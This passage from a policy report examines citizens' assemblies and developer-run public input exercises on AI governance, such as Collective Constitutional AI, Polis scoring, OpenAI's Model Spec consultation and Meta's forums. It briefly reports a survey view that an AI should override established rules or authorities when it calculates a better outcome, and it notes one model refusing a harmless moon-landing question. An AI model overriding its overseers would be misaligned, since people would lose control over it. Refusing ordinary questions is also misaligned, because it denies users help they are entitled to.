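The Belgian participants came to trust AI more and fear it less, while their trust in political institutions hardly changed. The Taiwanese participants became more likely to see benefits but also more likely to see harm. They also became less supportive of several strict rules. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell the most, perhaps because members heard that fraudsters could exploit the information, though the ministry's results do not include their reasons.

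In the Belgian questionnaire, the average score for AI as a threat to employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, yet the panel warned in its message on work of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps members thought governments could manage the problem, or perhaps a short questionnaire is a poor summary of what they concluded over three weekends.

Neither survey shows that deliberation caused the changes, because neither compared members with similar people who did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in polling people before and after discussion, made this comparison in October 2025. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an exercise on a Colorado law about AI that makes decisions about people, with 202 participants from across the country and another 52 from Colorado. The researchers compared both groups with control groups,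 which can rule out the possibility that everyone's views changed because of something in the news.

Even with a control group, researchers can't tell whether members were persuaded by good arguments or by a slanted choice of speakers. This is a particular concern for the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed it in person and report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the experts for the last one to restore balance. If the organisers chose speakers to make members more positive, the rise in trust in AI by the end is unsurprising.

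Nesta's panels raise a milder version of the same problem. One panel discussed Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Afterwards, 74% of its members thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). But only 13% had been satisfied with how social care worked. People may accept a tool because the present service is bad, without becoming more favourable to AI.

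In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Kathy Peach of Nesta argues that when people are given context, their fear of AI gives way to more practical criticism. She contrasts the panels with a poll in which 41% of the British public called AI in the public sector dangerous or unproven and 29% called it transformative. The comparison is suggestive, but the poll was about AI in general, while each panel judged one modest tool. Learning more can also turn people against a technology, as in Britain's 2003 GM debate, when attitudes hardened as people found out more.

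### Whether everyone else trusts the result

An assembly can give AI something like a social licence only if people who didn't take part accept its decisions. This is the point with the least evidence. There seems to be no experiment on how the public reacts to an assembly on AI, so the best available tests come from assemblies on other topics.

In a 2023 article, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere reported an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision that politicians made in the usual way. Others read that the government had first asked a panel of citizens chosen by lot, and then either followed its recommendations or didn't. Compared with the usual process, the panel tended to increase political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full, but to reduce it when the government did not adopt them.

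So a government that convenes an assembly and ignores it may end up worse off than if it had never asked. That is a risk for anyone who sees an assembly as an easy way to calm people down about AI. But the researchers told participants in the experiment about the panel, and most people never hear about a real one. The Belgian members wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the country's media took in them.

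James Pow, van Dijk and Sofie Marien found in Northern Ireland in 2020 that people considered an assembly more legitimate if they saw its members as people like themselves. Nearly nine in ten members of the Taiwanese assembly had been to college, so a factory worker who learned this might reasonably consider it less legitimate.

Oregon has tested a way for small citizens' panels to inform voters who did not take part. From 2010, panels of about two dozen voters spent several days studying a proposal on the state ballot and wrote a page about it for the official pamphlet that goes to every voter. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues found that people who read the panel's page on a plan for longer minimum prison sentences were less likely to support it. The plan passed anyway, and many voters had not heard of the panel. But those who read the page could consider the panel's reasons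 and decide for themselves, so they did not have to defer blindly to its members, which is the danger Cristina Lafont sees in giving panels power.

### Who sets the question

A sponsor can influence a panel's result without telling members what to think. Petit and Oleart note that Belgium's panel had to discuss how AI should develop, which left little room to ask whether it should. The organisers gave members no initial briefing on what AI was, but circulated a list of books and films that included *Blade Runner 2049* and books by Microsoft's president and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. When a member asked why a talk on AI in war had discussed Ukraine but not Israel, a moderator interrupted.

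Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", an exercise that made existing policy look as if the public had asked for it. They present good evidence that the process was biased, but the panel's conclusions fit the charge less well. Members said that monopolies gave too much power to a few companies and might endanger democracy, a criticism those companies were unlikely to welcome. If the sponsor was trying to control the result, it did not fully succeed.

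The Snohomish assembly had a similar argument over scope. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of data centres and the environment. The facilitators wanted to focus on what the county controlled. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation these went into the final report as an appendix. The county's executive also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people whose work they were writing rules for.

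A sponsor can also consult the public too late. Some members of the Magic Notes panel thought the public should have been consulted before more than 100 councils had piloted the tool (Nesta). Snohomish members were dismayed to see how many AI systems the county already used, and one asked what the point of the assembly was. By then, rejecting a tool would have meant taking it away from staff who had started to rely on it.

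### Advice and binding votes

All these panels were only advisory. Critics object that assemblies take power from elected representatives, and Democracy Technologies reports that before the 2024 election the British Labour Party dropped a plan to use them, partly because of such arguments. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers of the Belgian panel, replied that its aim was not to replace legislators. This is fair, but it also leaves legislators free to ignore or change the advice. France's president promised to pass on his climate convention's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

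Voters in the towns that banned data centres in November 2026 had far more power than any of these panels, because they could stop a building and their council could not ignore the result. But most did not have three weekends to spend learning about electricity grids, and they could only answer yes or no to a question someone else had written, whereas an assembly can say it would accept a data centre under certain conditions.

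Citizens' assemblies and referendums can work together. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The assembly gave politicians a reason to hold a vote they had avoided for decades.

Voters do not always approve what an assembly proposes. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. In 2005 British Columbia held a referendum on the new voting system its assembly had proposed, and 57.7% voted in favour, just short of the required 60%. These defeats count against the view that an assembly's verdict can stand in for the public's. If a government had adopted the Irish amendments on the assembly's word, it would have acted against the wishes of most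 people who later voted.

A middle option is an assembly that only advises, but to which the government must respond. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and explain any it rejects. The University of Edinburgh has publicised a similar call for a permanent British assembly on AI. A permanent body would at least save organisers the months they spend setting up each new assembly.

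### Too slow and too local

Amodei published his call to pace AI on 12 September 2026, and the White House signed its accord with six companies 17 days later. The Snohomish assembly took about a year from the council's resolution to the final report. Taiwan's assembly was much faster, but its members had only one afternoon, which is too short to expect people to reach a settled view on superintelligence.

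Hélène Landemore, who has long defended assemblies, concedes that they may now be too slow on their own. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore's August 2026 essay, proposes three stages. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of people online and produce draft principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, national assemblies and, where possible, referendums would lead up to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments regularly violate but campaigners can still cite against them.

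The limited reach of these panels is harder to fix. Belgium's had no authority over companies in California, and Snohomish's had none outside the county government. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) call for a permanent assembly drawn from the whole world. The Global Assembly of 2021 is a precedent. It chose 100 people by lot from around the world to discuss climate change and presented their declaration at that year's UN climate summit, though governments did not have to respond. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, aims to make such exercises a regular part of international talks on AI.

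In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give a global assembly a more ambitious job. They think labs and governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to slow down if the others did too, and keeps racing only because it doubts that they would. Reassuring them takes inspectors who can see what each lab is doing and a witness whom every side believes. Inspectors who work for the labs, or for one government, will not reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang argue that an assembly independent of both labs and governments could help provide that reassurance.

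A global citizens' assembly on AI is an appealing idea, but it depends on every side trusting the assembly more than they trust one another. Members drawn by lot can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to rely on experts, and the American and Chinese governments would argue about who those experts should be. Roughly one member in six would come from China and might not feel free to disagree with the Chinese government in public, which the American government would be quick to point out.

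## Public input exercises run by or for AI developers

Since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI should behave. Some of these exercises involved the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit that works with several labs. Belgium's citizens' panel had no power over companies in California, but a frontier lab can change how its chatbot answers the next time it trains a model. People who advise a lab could therefore, in principle, see results sooner than people who advise a parliament.

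### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic steers its model Claude with a written constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project tested having the public write one. The researchers recruited 1,002 Americans to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on about 30 before they could write one.

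Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because changing a chatbot's constitution would not enable it to report anything. Many AI agents can now send email, so anyone repeating the exercise would need to reconsider whether to exclude that statement.

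The researchers also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed many people whom AI would still affect.

### How Polis ranks statements

Polis sorts people into opinion groups before ranking statements. If it ranked statements only by how many people agreed, a large group could outvote a small one every time. It places people on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, with those who vote alike close together, and then identifies clusters. In this exercise it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

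For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would agree with a given statement:

(agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

To estimate the share of a group that agrees with a statement, Polis adds one to the number of members who agreed and two to the number who voted, then divides the first by the second. This keeps a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and agreed, the estimate is two-thirds rather than 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates to get a score between 0 and 1, called group-aware consensus.

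Suppose 90 people in two groups vote on two statements.

| Statement | First group | Second group | Overall agreement | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 of 50 agree: 46 ÷ 52 = 0.88 | 10 of 40 agree: 11 ÷ 42 = 0.26 | 61% | 0.23 |
| B | 27 of 50 agree: 28 ÷ 52 = 0.54 | 24 of 40 agree: 25 ÷ 42 = 0.60 | 57% | 0.32 |

Statement A has more support overall, but B ranks higher because a majority of each group agrees with it. Multiplying the estimates gives a low score to any statement that one group strongly dislikes, however popular it is with the other.

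Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they took the public's top-ranked statements until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest-ranked statement they included scored 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72.

The public's constitution could therefore contain only rules that most people in both groups already accepted. On questions that divide Americans, such as whether a chatbot should protect offensive speech, neither side's position would be likely to qualify, so someone at the company still has to decide.

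*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. Polis protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own cluster. A small religious community scattered across both groups would not be protected.

### What the public's rules changed

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model compares pairs of possible answers against these instructions, and the chatbot learns from its choices which kind to give. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

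About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public's version had more about objectivity and about making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also had more rules about what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The public's model and the model with Anthropic's constitution performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found both about equally helpful, but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. The gap was equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

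A chatbot need not get worse when ordinary people write its rules. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely the model followed those rules. Participants also never said which rule should take priority when two conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models. The principle concerned respect for disability rights, and Anthropic added it for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, written mostly by its own staff. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the 2023 experiment showed that public drafting was technically feasible, but that Claude's constitution is still "corporate judgment".

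### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide what rules AI should follow (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning teams designed and tested methods, but OpenAI had not committed to using any of them.

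The same year, the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise for OpenAI in which members of the public ranked the risks of AI. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), participants were concerned about misuse and about people relying on AI too much, and wanted regulation.

OpenAI later asked for opinions on how its own models behave. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how they should respond to users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and the company then published a fuller exercise in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) says that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and that all of them had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot.

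Participants ranked replies without reviewing the Model Spec. OpenAI had one of its AI models rank the same replies according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the replies two at a time, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences. The model might therefore have ranked many replies as people do, regardless of what the Spec contained.

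Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used AI to help turn them into proposed changes to the Spec, and reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted, which clarified that a model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular audiences, and many wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored messages because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and postponed allowing erotica until it had done more work on safeguards.

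OpenAI's decision on political messages is easy to defend because, as the company points out, someone who judges one reply at a time has little reason to imagine a campaign that sends ten million of them. But OpenAI alone decided which risks outweighed the participants' wishes, and it did not check its final proposals with them. To its credit, it published the participants' answers, so outsiders can at least look for any it misread.

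### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums give people more opportunity to discuss the subject. Meta runs them with the Stanford laboratory that held the deliberation on Colorado's AI law. Participants again answer a questionnaire before and after they talk in small groups and question experts.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports on an October 2023 forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should deal with their users. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how far AI agents should personalise their help and act without being asked. Tech Policy Press's *Let the Public Govern AI* says that participants in these forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept people properly informed.

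In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents with five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. The 503 participants came from India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent act on its own if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

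Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results because openness leads to better and safer products and because other companies, researchers and governments can use what participants said. Before the results of the first AI forum came out, a Meta manager told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real" but that the company was still working out how to use this kind of input.

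Meta's account of the 2025 forum, updated in March 2026, does not name any product that the six companies changed. Some may have made changes without announcing them. Even a change that matched the forum's results would be weak evidence that the forum caused it, because a careful designer would probably have made an agent ask before spending someone's money anyway.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project began its Global Dialogues in February 2025 to ask people around the world about AI every two months. Participants give their opinions and reasons through an online system that uses AI to guide the discussion and translate. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, but its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds with more than 10,000 participants. The sixth round was about AI agents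 and fed into the forum that Meta and the other companies held, according to the organisation's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

Some of the results suggest that the public does not always want tighter control of AI than its developers do. Of the participants, 58% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Another question found that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that this would lead to a better outcome, a principle that would alarm most safety researchers.

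The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, which turns the public's priorities into tests for AI models. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organisation says in its review that Weval's tests influenced how companies adjusted models and planned releases in 2025, but it doesn't specify which models or how. It isn't a disinterested judge of how well the labs listen, because it lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders.

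### What developers rarely ask

The exercises with the clearest route into a product asked participants how a model should answer. This matters because a chatbot's habits when discussing politics could affect many people, but participants had no say over whether the company should build its next model, how quickly, or who should profit. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation to the first exercise read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which presupposes that there will be a chatbot.

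Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* complains that OpenAI's grants avoided the questions of who decides when to release new versions and who gets the money. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* says more bluntly that OpenAI's efforts look like "market research masquerading as a public good".

Two exercises published in 2026 asked broader questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the organisation's eighth Global Dialogue, which it ran with the non-profit Windfall Trust, on how to share the wealth that AI creates. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov carried out in late 2025. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27% included slowing development for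 safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

The Anthropic survey was far larger than any of the deliberative exercises, but respondents did not hear opposing arguments before answering, and Anthropic did not commit to any particular decision in response. So developers have given the public some influence over how models answer, but have only measured public opinion on profit and the pace of AI development.

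In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI thinks the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The public might like a say in it, and developers may not have asked because they suspect they wouldn't like the answer. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

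### Private companies and public authority

Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that a company that writes a constitution for AI claims an authority that only a political community can give. A country's constitution has authority partly because citizens can argue about it, vote on it and change it. A company that writes one for its model asks the public to trust it with political choices. Abiri accepts that publishing the principles helps, because people can read and criticise them, although they still can't tell why a model gave a particular answer.

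*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the published version of the 2026 critique of Claude's constitution, adds that a more thorough document can make this problem worse because it may appear to settle questions that legislatures and the public should keep debating. According to the essay, the constitution's answer to who decides is "Anthropic decides".

Inviting 1,000 people to vote on Polis would answer only part of Abiri's objection, because the rest of the country did not choose those participants and the company can still ignore their votes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds that AI companies have explored democratic approaches but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

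The companies agree with some of this criticism. OpenAI says no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it lists doubts about legitimacy among the limitations of its own exercise. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, still describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. Anthropic says companies should not set AI's direction alone, and has proposed that government be able to block or recall dangerous AI systems.

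Developers can also reply that someone has to choose how a model behaves. A chatbot will handle a question about abortion somehow even if nobody has voted on it, and consulting 1,000 people is surely better than consulting none. Companies are legally responsible for their products, so it would be reckless to let a panel overrule them on whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon. These are good reasons to hold such exercises and to keep some decisions out of them, but they don't explain why a company should have the last word on whether its model writes erotica.

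### What would make an exercise binding

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and said the result would be binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the threshold of roughly 300 million, so Facebook made the changes anyway. The company had set a threshold that was almost impossible to reach and kept the power to end the votes.

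An exercise is binding only if the company commits to following the result before knowing it and someone else can hold the company to that commitment. Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to this than any of the AI exercises. Meta has agreed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. The board's policy recommendations are not binding, but Just Security reports that a committee tracks how Meta responds and publishes an assessment. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

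A frontier lab could set up something similar for a few specified questions about how its models behave. It could pay the costs in advance, let an independent body choose the members, and sign a contract to follow their decision. Even so, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that companies' unusual governance arrangements have proved vulnerable to pressure from the large stakeholders who control their computing power.

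Public input would be harder to abandon if the law required it. Abiri proposes that citizens draft an AI constitution through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers would be legally required, or given strong incentives, to train every frontier model in the country on it. "AI courts" would then interpret the principles in particular cases and build up examples for training.

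A law on what AI models should say would bind the companies, but it would not necessarily give citizens much power. China already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but no citizens' assembly wrote that rule. In the United States, such a law would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a gentler method, in which a council would produce constitutions with public involvement and the federal government would buy only models trained on them. Labs could refuse, but few would want to lose the contracts, and other customers might come to prefer models that met the same standard. The government has used its purchasing power to influence AI before. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological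 neutrality, which his administration set without consulting a public panel.

None of these methods would let one company's panel control the pace of AI, because the company's rivals could continue developing it. A binding decision on pace would have to cover all the leading labs, which is one reason Landemore wants an assembly independent of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but Austin doubts that it will be accountable to the public. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that the financial body works because it is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the AI body has no government overseer. Public members could tell the AI body what people wanted, but they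 would have nobody to appeal to if the companies ignored them.
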